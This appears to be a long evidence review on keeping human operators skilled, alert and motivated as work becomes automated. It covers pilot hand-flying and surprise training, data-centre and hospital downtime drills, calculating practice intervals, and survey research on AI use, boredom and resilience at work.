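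Live work is usually the best way to practise when someone can catch a mistake before it does harm. For example, a programmer can write a feature without AI and have a colleague review it before release. When nobody could catch a mistake in time, a simulator is safer. Short periods of manual work that an employer already uses to restore attention also count as practice if they include the difficult parts of the task.

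Rotation suits organisations where some people still do the work by hand. It provides far more repetition than a few sessions a year, but it can leave both teams short of experienced people. Mental rehearsal and short tests can help between sessions, but they are poor substitutes for doing the task, especially when the right step depends on what the system is doing.

Employers should generally spread practice out. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) combined 63 studies and found that people who spaced their practice did 0.46 standard deviations better than people who did it all at once. The benefit varied with the task and the length of the gaps, but four half-hour sessions across a year are still likely to preserve more skill than one two-hour session.

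If practice is left to personal choice, the people who need it most may skip it. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but not more skill maintenance. These self-reports from a single survey cannot show that the attitude caused the behaviour, but they are a reason to schedule practice for everyone.

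### Hand-flying at airlines

Airlines can provide live practice fairly safely because one pilot can watch while the other flies by hand. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) summarises regulators' advice. In 2013 the European regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines include manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training and encourage it on ordinary flights where practical. In 2017 the FAA recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as is safe and practical. Its 2022 guidance describes manual flight as the foundation of a pilot's other flying skills. The FAA also advises airlines to encourage flying without the autopilot, automatic thrust or flight director.

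Frequent manual flying practice is mostly advised rather than required. According to Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, the rules require regular proficiency checks and, since 2019, training in how to prevent and recover from a loss of control. They do not specifically require manual practice more often than the annual check, and examiners do not consistently assess manual flying as a separate skill.

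Many pilots get little practice as a result. In a 2020 survey by IATA, the airlines' trade association, 96% of pilots agreed that strong manual skills are essential for safety, but 55% said they had very limited opportunities to fly by hand on routine flights. Long-haul pilots get the least practice because they rarely land. If the pilots in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues flew the last five minutes before each landing by hand, the long-haul captains would get 17 minutes of practice a month and the short-haul first officers would get 83 minutes.

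The captains flew much less precisely than the first officers, although both groups had four simulator events a year. Haslbeck and colleagues think everyday flying is the most likely explanation. The content of the sessions may also have mattered, because the captains' last two sessions had focused on decisions, while the first officers' last two had focused on manual flying. An airline that counts only simulator sessions would have recorded the same amount of practice for both groups.

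Leonidov proposes a simulator session every three months for basic flying without the autopilot or flight director, and a yearly session on stalls and other emergencies. Pilots would also fly some take-offs and approaches by hand on ordinary flights, and practise navigating without the flight computer. The airline would use flight data to find pilots who rarely fly by hand and offer them coaching. Leonidov reports no trial of this programme, but combining live and simulated practice makes sense because each covers something the other misses.

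Accident and incident records show one gap in live practice. Leonidov counted 73 cases of loss of control in industry reports from 2010 to 2024. Eighteen happened in cruise or at high altitude, and the reports on 12 of those cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of the problem or wrong control movements. Hand-flying approaches on clear days would not prepare pilots for these events, so they need to practise them in a simulator. Pilots who fly by hand but let the computer navigate also get no practice at keeping track of the flight, which was the weaker skill in the tests by Casner and colleagues.

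A useful policy would state which parts of a flight pilots may fly by hand, and in what weather and traffic. It would make the pilot who isn't flying responsible for monitoring, and let either pilot call for the autopilot at any time. The airline should record how long pilots fly by hand, with which systems off and in what conditions. It could then set a monthly minimum for hand-flying and give extra simulator time to long-haul pilots who can't reach it.

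### Manual drills in data centres

Data centres have a similar problem. Weinschenk (2026), in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, reports that outages have become less frequent but more severe over five years of tracking by the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry. Staff therefore get less practice from real events, while each event matters more. Managers also described staff who focused so hard on scanning QR codes during inspections that they missed visible fuel and coolant leaks.

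Weinschenk recommends manual drills for staff of every role and experience level. The consultancy Great Circle suggests that engineers release some software by hand at low-risk times and practise investigating faults without their AI tools. Neither supports this advice with trial results, and Weinschenk acknowledges that there is little direct research on skill loss in data centres.

A data centre could start with an inspection that puts no customer at risk. Once a month, a technician would walk round the equipment without the scanner or the AI's list of faults, note anything that looks, sounds or smells wrong, and then check those notes against the system's results. Starting the backup cooling by hand is riskier, so the team should do it when demand is low, with a second technician watching and a tested way to return to automatic control.

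### Working out how often to practise

An invented example shows how to turn a rate of forgetting into a schedule. Suppose 95% of technicians can start the backup cooling correctly just after practice, but only 80% can after six months without it. The employer has decided that the success rate must not fall below 88%. If it falls exponentially, it loses the same proportion every month:

monthly rate of loss = ln(95 / 80) / 6 = 0.0286

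time to reach 88% = ln(95 / 88) / 0.0286 = 2.7 months

The technicians therefore need to practise about every 2.7 months if each session restores the success rate to 95%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Practice needed every |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.7 months |
| Success falls to 80% in three months | 1.3 months |
| Success falls to 80% in twelve months | 5.3 months |
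| The lowest acceptable rate is 85% | 3.9 months |
| The lowest acceptable rate is 90% | 1.9 months |
| Each session restores success to only 92% | 1.6 months |
| Success falls in a straight line | 2.8 months |
| Success falls quickly at first, reaches 80% at six months and levels off at 78% | 1.5 months |

The practice interval barely changes if the exponential curve is replaced with a straight line, the shape Tatel found for skills involving movement. A rapid early fall in skill would nearly halve it. Such a fall is plausible for new procedures, given the large losses within two weeks in the waste-water experiments, so an employer should test people after a few weeks as well as after six months.

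The formula may make the measurements look more certain than they are. If 32 of 40 technicians succeed after six months, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 65% to 90%. Even if the starting rate of 95% is exact, the right practice interval could be from about five weeks to about eight months.

Leonidov's estimate of how often pilots need practice depends heavily on the assumed rate of skill loss. Leonidov assumes that mental skills fall by half in four months, and concludes that pilots need practice every 1.3 months to stay above 80% of their original level. The paper also cites a loss of 30% in four months, which would give an interval of 2.5 months by the same formula. It attributes the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, but they had no earlier scores for their pilots and so could not have measured such a decline.

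An employer can better estimate how quickly its people forget a skill by starting every practice session with one unaided attempt, before any coaching. If it records each result and the time since the last practice, it will gradually build a forgetting curve for that task and those people. It could also compare intervals by having some people practice every two months and others every four, as long as someone else can cover the task if it goes wrong. An acceptable team average can hide people who forget much faster, so anyone who repeatedly fails the opening attempt needs practice sooner than the rest.

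### Signs that a schedule is failing

People can complete all their scheduled practice without keeping the skills they need. For example, pilots who fly by hand only in clear weather at quiet airports can log many hours and still be unprepared for a crosswind or a busy approach. Practice logs should therefore record how difficult the conditions were. Repeating one familiar scenario causes a similar problem because people learn that scenario and its cues, so they need separate training to prepare for surprises.

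Low scores at the start of sessions and high scores at the end suggest that the gaps between sessions are too long. An employer that records only the final scores will miss this. If people are still below standard at the end of a session, more frequent sessions of the same kind may not help, and the employer should change the teaching or make the sessions longer.

Managers may also cancel practice whenever work gets busy, or let the same few enthusiasts do all of it. Tracking how long each person has gone without practice will reveal both problems, which a team average can hide. When the work involves AI, someone should also check that people practised without it, since some of the programmers Shen and Tamkin told not to use AI used it anyway.

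## Training people for unexpected automation failure

A technician may start the backup cooling perfectly in every monthly drill because they know beforehand what has failed and what to do. Such drills don't prepare people to notice a real automation failure, work out what is wrong and choose a response, perhaps seconds after an alarm has startled them.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a rapid bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as the loud bang when lightning strikes an aircraft. Surprise is the reaction to events that do not match a person's expectations. In *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain that surprise lasts longer than startle. People who cannot make sense of what they are seeing may become stressed, feel that they have lost control and then lose situation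 awareness.

Startled or surprised pilots may freeze, make hasty decisions or overreact at the controls, according to EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*. Startle causes stress, which takes up working memory and makes it harder to direct attention. Surprised people have to replace their understanding of the situation, and until they do, they may not know which readings matter. Startle and surprise often occur together, and the stress from one makes it harder to recover from the other.

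A failure can also surprise people without startling them. *Unexpected Events Training (OGHFA BN)*, a briefing note for aviation, counts the absence of an expected event as a surprise and warns that people may "see" or "hear" what they expected even when it does not happen. Loud noises in a simulator would not prepare anyone for this kind of failure, such as a screen that silently stops updating.

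Unexpected events in flight can raise pilots' heart rates and make it harder for them to process important information, but in some experiments startle had little effect or even improved performance on demanding tasks. Trainers should therefore spend at least as much time helping people understand an unexpected event as helping them stay calm.

### Emergencies that pilots know are coming

Kinney (2018) notes from accident reports that pilots sometimes respond wrongly to emergencies they have practised many times, such as an engine failure. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested one possible reason in a 2013 study, described in the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, both in the familiar way and without warning. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came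 as they did in training, but their responses were worse and varied much more from pilot to pilot when the emergencies were unexpected.

The pilots evidently knew the right responses, so more practice of the same kind would probably not have helped them much. They needed practice in recognising each emergency and choosing what to do.

Annemarie Landman and her colleagues similarly found that airline pilots handled stalls worse when the stalls surprised them. One pilot said he had pictured a different task and had to change that picture quickly. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in predictable scenarios are "brittle". She added that it was still unclear whether, and how much, training had to surprise or stress pilots.

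### Varied and unpredictable practice

Landman's team then compared predictable practice with more varied practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised for about half an hour, making 14 short flights with an engine or rudder failure. The team assigned pilots to the two groups mostly at random, but moved three to keep the groups similar in experience.

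All the pilots then took a surprise test that combined the two problems. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling each problem, but had never landed with both.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew before each new fault | Which fault would occur and how to respond | Only that something would fail |
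| Order of the faults | All the flights with one fault, then all those with the next | Mixed |
| Timing of the fault and side affected | Mostly the same | Different each time |
| Landed on the runway in the surprise test | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When this aircraft flies slowly with one weak engine, adding power to the good engine can roll it over. Three pilots in the predictable group added power as they lost control, which made the problem worse. Pilots in the varied group used much less power at low speed and rated the problem as easier to understand. During practice, they had spent more time working out what was wrong, which probably taught them how power, speed and control were related.

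The difference between the groups is large, but with only ten pilots in each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 87 percentage points. The test also came soon after practice, so it does not show whether the benefit would last until the next yearly check.

Varied practice looks worse during training. Pilots in the varied group generally took longer to identify the faults, so an instructor judging the two methods by performance in the session would have chosen the wrong one. Trainers should compare methods with a later, unrehearsed test.

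### Practising under stress

Stress exposure training, also called stress inoculation training, prepares people to do their job under pressure. It has three phases:

1. People learn what stress does to their body and thinking, and which kinds of stress to expect in their work.
2. They learn ways to cope, such as slow breathing or a fixed order for checking instruments, and practise them in calm conditions.
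3. They do the real task under gradually increasing stress, with noise, time pressure or several faults at once.

In the third phase, people rehearse their actual duties, which sets this training apart from a general course on workplace resilience. Starting with severe stress could teach them only that they cannot cope.

A 1996 meta-analysis of 37 studies with 1,837 participants, by Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, found that this training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. Because the results are averaged across many kinds of task, they do not show how much the training would help an operator whose automation has just failed. Trials with pilots are more relevant to that question.

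In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) tested a four-step routine called COOL. Pilots calm down by taking a deep breath and relaxing their shoulders and hands. They then observe the aircraft by reading out its speed, altitude and angles, outline what might be wrong, and lead by making a plan and carrying it out. Twenty-four airline pilots heard the same talk about startle and surprise and flew the same practice scenarios. Half of them also learned the routine and practised it with feedback.

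Each pilot then flew alone through four unexpected problems: a stuck wing flap, cargo that broke loose, a false stall warning and a false speed reading. The researchers scored each pilot against a list of good responses.

| Part of the response | Good responses, taught COOL | Good responses, not taught COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
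| Decisions afterwards | 60% | 34% |

The differences in immediate control and in later decisions were both statistically significant. COOL seems to have helped pilots plan, for example to allow themselves a longer approach to the runway, but it distracted some of them from flying. When the cargo broke loose, the nose pitched up sharply. Of the eight pilots in the COOL group who let the nose rise too far and whose recordings survived, five started reading out the instruments before they had brought it back down, although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first.

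The pilots who learned COOL reported somewhat more anxiety and mental effort than the others, though these differences could be due to chance. A trainer who judged the routine by how relaxed people felt would have missed its benefit. The experiment may have exaggerated how much the routine distracts pilots, because the participants knew the researchers wanted them to use it.

*Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* proposes a shorter routine, "Aviate, Breathe, Check", partly because COOL was too demanding for some pilots. The new routine puts control of the aircraft first. Pilots in the COOL trial also suggested that only the pilot who isn't flying in a two-person crew should read out the instruments. Both changes make sense for other work. For example, a control-room operator could first put the plant in a steady state, then breathe and look at the whole display before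 settling on a cause.

Hearing about a routine is probably not enough to make people use it. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019), 38 airline pilots watched a video about the method and then flew a scenario where they could apply it. Only 18% did, and many doubted that it suited the situation. In the COOL trial, by contrast, pilots who had practised with feedback used the whole routine about 90% of the time. The routines and scenarios differed, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

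Pilots generally like these methods, but their ratings are weak evidence that the methods work. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM developed one for EASA and tried it in an ordinary training slot with 40 KLM pilots, who rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average. As Landman and colleagues point out, the pilots' task was to carry out the steps properly, so the trial could not show whether the method improved their decisions. In a survey of pilots, *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, 95% had been startled or surprised in flight. They rated breathing techniques as more effective than other methods, but only 23% had received training in them.

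Pilots at some airlines already use such routines at work. One is the Reset method, which Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues describe as physical distancing, breathing and muscle relaxation, followed by checks. Vlaskamp and colleagues interviewed ten pilots who had learned such a method. The pilots found it useful and said it reduced their stress, but they did not use it often. An employer that teaches a routine should therefore check in later drills whether people remember it without a prompt.

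### Showing people the automation's errors

Operators who have only seen their automation work have little reason to doubt it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing it fail during training helps, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to manage a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that detected and diagnosed faults. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of the ten faults.

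In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Error by the student | Only warned | Saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The students who had only been warned did much better after their first missed alarm. They learned the same lesson as the others, but during the test, when a missed alarm would have done harm in a real spacecraft. Missed alarms in training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Conversely, in an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look for problems any more often when the aid was silent.

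Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to follow a later wrong one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students work with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen it fail followed it, compared with nine of the other 44. Students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but those who had seen the early failure continued to check more of the relevant readings than the others.

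Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Training should therefore require trainees to do more than open the right screens. Before approving a diagnosis, they could state each important reading and whether it fits the diagnosis. The instructor can then tell whether someone failed to look, failed to take in what they saw or trusted the machine over the evidence.

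The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is consistent with this, because some students still followed the wrong advice, but reducing the bias is worthwhile even if training cannot eliminate it. The kind of instruction may matter. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, people who learned about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, while people reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. Telling staff that they are accountable is therefore a poor substitute for showing them the system's errors.

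*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) similarly argues that people learning about AI need direct experience of its failures as well as facts about them. It draws on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weak version of a misleading argument helps people resist stronger ones. It cites a meta-analysis in which this resistance extended to arguments that people had not practised against.

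Protection against one kind of automation error may not extend to another. In the life-support experiments it did not, even when both kinds came from the same aid. An employer should therefore show staff an example of every important kind of error. A lawyer learning to use an AI assistant might check one contract summary with an invented clause, one that leaves out a real clause, and one that reports every clause correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. Some summaries should also be sound, so that the trainee learns to tell good work from bad instead of rejecting everything.

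### Building a downtime drill for a hospital

A hospital's downtime drill prepares staff to care for patients when its computer systems are unavailable. Many of the choices in designing one also apply to drills in a control room or an office. The drill should start with the failures that would matter most, drawn from the hospital's own incidents, other hospitals' reports and the people who maintain the system. A complete outage is the easiest failure to notice, so a hospital that practises only outages won't train staff to notice less obvious failures, which may be the hardest step.

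| Failure of the medication record | What staff see | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | No record opens | Switch to paper and find each patient's current prescriptions |
| Partial failure | Records open, but new laboratory results do not arrive | Notice the gap and phone the laboratory |
| Silent failure | Yesterday's doses appear as today's | Notice the mismatch, stop relying on the record and warn other wards |
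| Faulty recovery | The system returns without the doses given during the outage | Compare the record with the paper notes before giving more medicine |

Staff should practise partial and silent failures on a training copy of the system with fictional patients, because a false entry in a real record could lead to an overdose. They can practise a complete outage on a working ward if everyone knows it is a drill, the real record stays available and a senior nurse can stop the exercise. The hospital can announce a drill and still keep it unpredictable by not revealing which fault will occur or when in the session it will happen.

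The hospital should vary the time of day, the ward and the first sign of trouble from drill to drill. If every drill takes place on a Tuesday morning, night staff will get no practice, and nobody will discover problems that occur only later in the day, such as the cupboard with the paper forms being locked after six o'clock. Each drill should also use the number and mix of staff who would normally be on duty, including temporary workers, because extra experts can make a weak plan look sound.

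Monthly drills may still miss some people. Suppose a ward has 40 nurses, with six on duty at any time, and runs one drill a month. If each drill involves a random six, the chance that a particular nurse misses all 12 in a year is 0.85 to the power of 12, or about 14%. Five or six nurses would get no practice that year, so the ward needs a list of who has taken part.

Observers should score detection, diagnosis and recovery separately, because a delay in each calls for a different remedy. In a hypothetical drill, hospital staff take 22 minutes to notice that laboratory results have stopped arriving, four to find out why and 12 to get the missing results by phone. The total is 38 minutes, and the hospital wants it below 30. Even if more practice halved the time for diagnosis and recovery, the total would fall only to 30, but a display that showed when the last result arrived might cut detection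 to five minutes and the total to 21.

The score should also reflect whether people acted safely before they knew the cause. A nurse who stops a doubtful dose and phones the pharmacist has responded well, even if finding the cause takes another ten minutes. Scoring people only on whether they identify the cause would encourage them to guess.

The debrief should take place soon afterwards, while people still remember what they saw and thought. The leader can ask each person what they first noticed, what they believed was happening and what would have helped. If managers use the answers in appraisals, staff will have reason to hide their mistakes, and the hospital will learn less. Someone who repeatedly misses the same fault should still get more practice, but when several people miss it, the hospital should look first at the display, the procedure and staffing levels. The hospital should assign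 someone to make each agreed change, then test it in a later drill.

The experiments with pilots and students give some reason to expect this approach to help, but a hospital ward is a different setting. A hospital could check whether it does by comparing how well staff handle an unfamiliar fault before and after several months of drills, or by starting the drills on half its wards and giving every ward the same test at the end.

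### Upset-recovery training at airlines

An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight. Under the limits Landman and colleagues used, which were based on the FAA's definition, an aircraft is in an upset if it banks more than 45 degrees or its nose rises more than 25 degrees. Recovering from a stall, which the Air France crew never did, often feels wrong because the pilot has to lower the nose when the aircraft may already be losing height.

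Pilots first need to learn the recovery movements in announced exercises, because those who do not know how to recover from a stall will gain little from being surprised by one. The instructor can then stop announcing the upset and vary its cause, timing and what the pilots are doing when it starts. Some exercises should begin with a long, quiet period on autopilot, so that the pilots also have to rebuild their awareness of the situation.

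Training should also include false alarms. In the COOL trial, a bird damaged a sensor soon after take-off and set off a continuous stall warning, though the aircraft was flying normally. The correct response was still to lower the nose or climb less steeply first, then work out whether the warning was true. Pilots who practise only real stalls may never learn to question a warning safely, but too many false warnings may make them hesitate when a stall is real. Instructors should include both and require the same safe first action each time.

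There is better evidence for parts of this training than for whole programmes. The experiments on varied practice and on COOL both used a small aircraft with one pilot at the controls and tested people the same day, so they cannot show how many accidents an airline's programme prevents. A single airline could not measure this either, because accidents are so rare. It should instead test crews on upsets they have not rehearsed, several months after their training.

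An instructor can surprise pilots in a simulator, but the pilots know they will not die, and they expect something to go wrong in a training session. In the study comparing varied and predictable practice, pilots generally reported being more surprised than startled. A good result in a simulator is therefore stronger evidence that people can understand a strange event than that they can do so while frightened.

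### Failures nobody has imagined

Someone has to choose what will fail in each drill. Maintenance staff, new employees and people from other organisations may suggest failures that the designers missed, but nobody can list every possible failure. A team that has passed 20 drills has shown that it can handle those 20 situations and probably some similar ones, but it may do no better than an untrained team when something very different fails.

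The experiment on varied practice also tested whether the training helped pilots handle an unrelated surprise. Besides the engine and rudder problem, all the pilots faced a speed display that gradually became wrong, which had nothing to do with what they had practised. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice had taught pilots to apply what they knew about engines and rudders in a new situation, but it had not made them measurably better at handling surprises in general.

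People can sometimes manage a failure that they do not understand. None of the 24 pilots in the COOL trial worked out that cargo had shifted, and most blamed the controls that raise and lower the nose. But nearly all of them kept the aircraft flying, and some found that reducing power helped bring the nose down. Drills can prepare people for this by sometimes withholding the cause and scoring whether they reach a safe state, test their controls cautiously and ask for help. The organisation still has to give them manual controls and a safe way to stop.

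## Protecting motivation, confidence and mental health

Training prepares operators for the rare occasions when automation fails, but they also need a reason to do the job well the rest of the time. Automation can remove the parts of the job that gave them one. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company reads each file, decides what the company owes and writes to the customer. The company then installs an AI system that makes the decision and drafts the letter, and the handler checks and approves both.

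| Feature of the work | Settling claims | Approving the AI's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The handler chooses the order and the method | The system sets the order and the pace |
| Variety | Reading, phoning, judging and writing | Mostly reading |
| Use of skill | The handler works out the hard cases | The reasoning arrives finished |
| Feedback | An appeal shows the handler where they went wrong | An appeal may reflect the AI's mistake or the handler's |
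| Contact with others | The handler phones customers and asks colleagues for advice | The handler rarely needs to talk to anyone |
| Responsibility and power | The handler answers for their own decisions | The handler answers for decisions they had seconds to check |

The company could have avoided most of these changes by having the AI gather the documents and leaving the decision to the handler. *From humans to AI* cites a study relevant to the loss of contact, in which people who did creative work with another person became more confident and motivated, while people who worked with AI showed no significant gain.

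Psychologists often analyse such changes with the job demands–resources model. In this model, demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload, and high demands exhaust people. Resources, such as training, good tools and a say in decisions, motivate people and help them reach their goals, cope with the demands or develop.

An AI system can be a demand or a resource, depending on how the employer uses it. Suppose the handler used to write 20 letters a day at 20 minutes each, and the AI's drafts cut the time per letter to eight minutes. If the target stays at 20, the handler gains four hours a day for difficult cases, phone calls and practice. If the company raises the target to 50, the handler spends the same 400 minutes as before, but all of it on checking. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of research, concludes that AI can free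 time for creative work or intensify work through higher expectations and more monitoring.

### Boredom after working with AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people on how using generative AI for one task affects the next. Some participants used ChatGPT for an office task, such as writing a performance review, and then did another without it, while others did both without AI (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

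*Research*, an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, summarises the team's results. People did better work on the first task when they used AI. But when they moved on to a task they had to do without it, their interest in the work for its own sake fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same among people who never had AI. On a seven-point scale, an 11% fall from a score of 5 would be about half a point.

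The researchers suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating, and that ordinary work then seems dull by comparison. Loss of control cannot fully explain the boredom. People felt less in control while they used the AI, but they became bored when they went back to working alone and felt in control again. Employers who give people back control should therefore not expect their interest to recover at once.

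These ratings cover only two short tasks, so they do not show whether the boredom lasts for an afternoon or builds up over years. The warning about burnout goes beyond the data. Still, the result fits the experiments in which people gave up on problems sooner after losing an AI assistant.

The article recommends alternating between AI-assisted and independent work, although people's interest dropped when they switched from AI-assisted to solo work. Its more specific advice, to do demanding solo work at the start of the day and AI-assisted work later, is better because it avoids most of those switches and gives people regular practice without AI. The experiments did not test any of the recommendations.

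### Approving work or taking part in it

How people share the work with AI also affects how they feel about it. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write two 1,000-word stories on separate days, one without AI and one with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the students to one of three ways of using ChatGPT. Some could only approve or reject what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit, and were told not to add their own ideas. Others devised and outlined the story before the AI wrote it. The rest worked with the AI throughout.

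The students who only approved the AI's work rated the process as less flexible over time, with their average falling from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale and no comparable fall in the other groups. They were less satisfied with the AI's help, even though they credited it with more of the story. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". They also wrote less often about being proud of the result or about working in partnership with the AI.

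Some of these differences are uncertain. The researchers compared the groups on ten themes in the students' written reflections. After correcting for the ten comparisons, the difference in partnership remained statistically significant, but the difference in pride narrowly missed significance. Changes in satisfaction from one day to the next did not differ significantly between groups. The students also used an old model, and people may care more about authorship when they write a story than when they process an invoice.

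Involving people more did not take significantly longer, which is the most useful result for a manager. The stories were no worse, and people who worked with the AI throughout produced significantly better ones, relative to their first day, than people who only approved its output. Employers may therefore be able to keep people involved without losing the time that AI saves, at least on work of this kind.

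*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research with a similar result, in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with the AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. Accountability can evidently be good for people when they have real influence over the outcome.

### Surveys of AI use and resilience

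Three surveys published in 2026 looked at AI, psychological resilience and well-being at work. All three measured resilience by asking people about themselves, so none shows how well the participants would cope with a real automation failure.

In *From threat to strength*, Ji and Wu (2026) surveyed 332 accounting and finance staff in China. They asked about AI use first, about the job and its meaning two weeks later, and about resilience two weeks after that. People who used AI more reported greater resilience (a correlation of 0.44). In their statistical model, meaningful work accounted for about half of this link. People who used AI more found their work more meaningful, and those who found their work more meaningful reported more resilience.

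This indirect link was more than twice as strong in simple jobs as in complex ones. Perhaps AI relieves a bookkeeper of tedious reconciliations but takes over some of the judgement that a senior auditor enjoys. The differences in resilience were small in absolute terms. Participants rated their own resilience at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and each extra point of AI use was associated with a rating about 0.2 points higher.

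In *Competing strain and resource pathways linking AI-enabled work systems to employee wellbeing*, Sathish and Indradevi (2026) surveyed 516 IT staff in India twice, about four weeks apart. They examined technostress (the strain of coping with technology at work) and resilience as possible links between AI use and well-being. People who used AI more reported more of both, but only resilience had a statistically significant link to well-being once the model took the other factors into account.

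| Factor | Change in well-being, in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in the factor |
|---|---|
| Support from the organisation | 0.373 higher |
| Resilience | 0.147 higher |
| Technostress | 0.020 lower (not significant) |

Sathish and Indradevi emphasise that resilience mattered more than technostress, but support from the organisation had a much stronger link to well-being than either. They measured support by asking about things an employer can provide, such as AI training, technical help and communication. The link from AI use to well-being through resilience was tiny, at 0.038 standard deviations more well-being for each standard deviation more AI use.

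The survey is also only weak evidence that technostress is harmless. Before any adjustment, people with more technostress reported greater well-being (a correlation of 0.37) and more resilience (0.57), which is strange if the questions measured strain. Some participants may have tended to agree with every statement, and others may have had busy, interesting jobs that raised all their scores.

Chu and Chu (2026), in *When resilience backfires*, surveyed 482 managers in Chinese manufacturing companies, using three questionnaires three months apart. Managers who reported more AI surveillance of their work felt less autonomy and more distress. The researchers expected the link between surveillance and distress to be weaker among resilient managers, but it was stronger. Each extra point of surveillance was associated with 0.405 points more distress among managers with high resilience and 0.139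 points more among those with low resilience. Those figures seem to compare managers a full point above and below average resilience, though the paper describes the gap as one standard deviation, or 0.76 points. Using 0.76 gives 0.37 and 0.17, so the link is still stronger among resilient managers.

The paper's results do not show that resilience harmed these managers, although its title suggests that it did. At an average level of surveillance, each extra point of resilience went with 0.22 points less distress. According to the model's coefficients, this advantage would be about half a point at the lowest level of surveillance and almost nothing at the highest. Resilient managers were therefore no worse off than the others at any level of surveillance, but their resilience seemed to give them very little protection when surveillance was heaviest.

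Chu and Chu suggest that resilient people treat surveillance as a challenge and put pressure on themselves to beat it, though they did not test this explanation. They also found that managers who understood how the AI systems made decisions felt somewhat more autonomy and less distress. These links were weaker than those with surveillance, so explaining the monitoring to employees probably does not make up for the harm of excessive monitoring.

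### Why these surveys cannot show cause

A survey can link AI use to resilience even when neither affects the other. Suppose half of a company's staff have good managers, who choose useful AI tools and look after people. 70% of these staff use AI heavily and 70% are resilient. Under poor managers, both figures are 30%. Even if AI has no effect on resilience, 58% of the heavy users will be resilient, compared with 42% of everyone else. A survey that did not ask about managers would make AI look beneficial.

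The influence could also run the other way, because resilient people may be more willing to try a new tool. Ji and Wu did not measure resilience at the start, so they cannot tell whether it rose after people used AI. Chu and Chu measured it three months after distress, and by then the distress may already have lowered some managers' resilience. Asking the questions at different times reduces the effect of a passing mood, but it does not rule out either explanation.

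Surveys of current staff also miss anyone who has left. Sathish and Indradevi included only people who had used AI at work for at least three months, so their survey left out anyone who had found it unbearable and quit. A statistical model does not prove that AI has its effects through meaning or resilience either, because the researchers decide the causal order of the factors in advance.

An employer that introduces AI at randomly chosen sites first, to measure skill loss, could get better evidence by also asking staff at every site these questions before and after that first rollout. It could also give all the teams the AI but have some approve its work and others share the work with it.

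### Training people or changing their jobs

Many employers respond to stress by offering resilience programmes. A 2016 meta-analysis by Vanhove and colleagues combined 42 samples from 37 studies of these programmes at work. On average, participants did 0.21 standard deviations better on the measured outcomes, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The benefit was 0.26 standard deviations soon after the programme but only 0.07 later, which would move that person to about the 53rd percentile.

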